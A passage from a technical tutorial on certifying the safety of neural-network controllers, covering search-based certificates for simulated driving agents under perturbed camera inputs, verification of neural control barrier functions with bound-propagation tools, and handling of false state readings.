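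Wu and colleagues tested TASC on three simulated driving tasks, where a state counts as unsafe if the car collides or comes within one unit of distance of another vehicle. Simulating every action sequence would be impractical. With five actions, for example, there are almost 10 million ten-step sequences. TASC explored less than 5 percent of the tree of possible action sequences for five-step certificates, less than 0.01 percent for ten steps and less than 0.001 percent for 15.

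Agents trained without attacks or with a basic form of adversarial training did not receive meaningful certificates. The most consistent training method used bound propagation through both networks to keep the chosen action stable, and separately trained the perception network to estimate the state accurately from perturbed images. Agents trained this way had good certificates and high reward in all three tasks.

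The method needs no safety critic because the simulator directly shows whether a state is unsafe. An agent with a filter could use the same search if bounds on the critic's output determined which actions the filter might approve. The search could also add up the costs along each branch and return the highest total.

The proof covers one starting state and at most 15 steps in the experiments, and it requires a deterministic environment. In one task, the other cars always drove at constant speed, which real drivers would not do. The simulator must also produce the right image for every state it visits, or the certificate may not hold for the real camera.

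### Verifying a neural barrier function

A validity certificate for a neural network usually concerns a control barrier function, B(x), which is zero or higher in the states that it rates as safe. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control, such as the braking force. The function is valid if it meets two conditions:

- B(x) is negative in every failure state.
- Wherever B(x) is zero or higher, some allowed control u satisfies ∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + αB(x) ≥ 0.

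The gradient ∇B is the rate at which B changes with the state. The second condition lets B fall while it is large, but not when it reaches zero, so the system can always stay among the states rated as safe.

The stopping margin x − v²/10 meets the second condition, because full braking keeps it constant. But suppose a network has learned x − v²/12, which would be correct for stronger brakes. At 10 m/s and 8.33 m from the wall, this margin is zero, and it shrinks at 1.67 m/s even under full braking. This state is a counterexample that proves the function invalid.

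Testing many states could miss such a counterexample, so a verifier must check the conditions over whole regions. General-purpose exact tools such as dReal can typically handle only three state variables or small networks, according to *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024). A ReLU network divides the state space into pieces on which it is linear, and *SEEV* saves work by checking only the pieces near the boundary where B is zero. It also trains the network to have fewer pieces there and adds any counterexamples to the training data.

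*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends bound propagation to the network's gradient. The method divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and computes linear bounds on B, its gradient and the system dynamics. The bounds may prove that both conditions hold throughout a region or that one fails. If they prove neither, the algorithm splits the region along its longest edge and tries again.

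The table shows their results on six systems with two to four state variables, using a consumer graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

| Neurons per layer | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | N/A |
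| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | N/A |

The method verified all six functions and was more than 300 times as fast as dReal on the two that dReal could also verify. Networks of the same size took anywhere from 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes, so size alone doesn't determine the time. Four state variables are also far fewer than the 49,152 numbers in one of the camera images described earlier.

The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues shows how to check the second condition with α,β-CROWN. The condition is linear in the control, so only the extreme controls, such as full braking and full acceleration, need testing. The tool first uses gradients to search for a counterexample, then applies bound propagation to the whole region, and splits the region only if both are inconclusive. If time runs out, it returns "unknown". The region must contain every state where B indicates safety, or the system could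 leave the region while B was still positive.

Both methods prove validity for the equations of motion the designer supplies. These equations can be a neural network, so in principle a designer could verify a latent safety filter against its world model. The proof would then apply to the real system only as far as the world model is accurate, and the model can be wrong about things like a slippery floor.

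### When a verified function receives a false state

The proof by Vertovec and colleagues covers B(x) at the true state x. A filter computes B at the state it receives, and the proof doesn't bound how far that value can be from B(x). The car that hit the wall at 5.5 m/s did so even though its safety function was exact.

If the designer knows the attacker's budget, output stability can close part of this gap. The stopping margin changes by 1 m for every meter of error in the distance reading. If the reading can be wrong by up to 3 m, a filter that keeps the apparent margin at 3 m or more also keeps the true margin at zero or more. For a general barrier function B with Lipschitz constant L and an input error of at most ε, the filter would keep the apparent value of B at Lε or more.

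This works for the car because braking is the right response at every distance consistent with the reading. Like GUARDIAN's guarantee, it can fail when the possible states require opposite responses, as when an aircraft might be near either edge of a runway.

Smoothing the verified function would reduce L, but the proof applies only to the original network. Smoothing can make a dangerous state look safe, as the narrow strip example shows, so the designer would have to verify the smoothed function as well.

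The verification can also include the false reading. Li and colleagues give a condition for systems with a bounded disturbance w, using a function V that is low in safe states. Suppose the disturbance adds at most 0.05 to V at each step, and V otherwise falls by at least 10 percent. If V starts at 0.5 or less, it can't exceed 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5 at the next step, or at any later one. The disturbance can be an error in the observation. The next state is then f(x, π(x + w)), where f is now the rule that gives the next state.

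The verifier would then check every combination of true state and error. This would prove that the attacked system stays safe, not only that a safe action exists. If every state variable has an error, a four-variable system has eight inputs to verify. The slowest check in the table above took 36 minutes and had at most four inputs.
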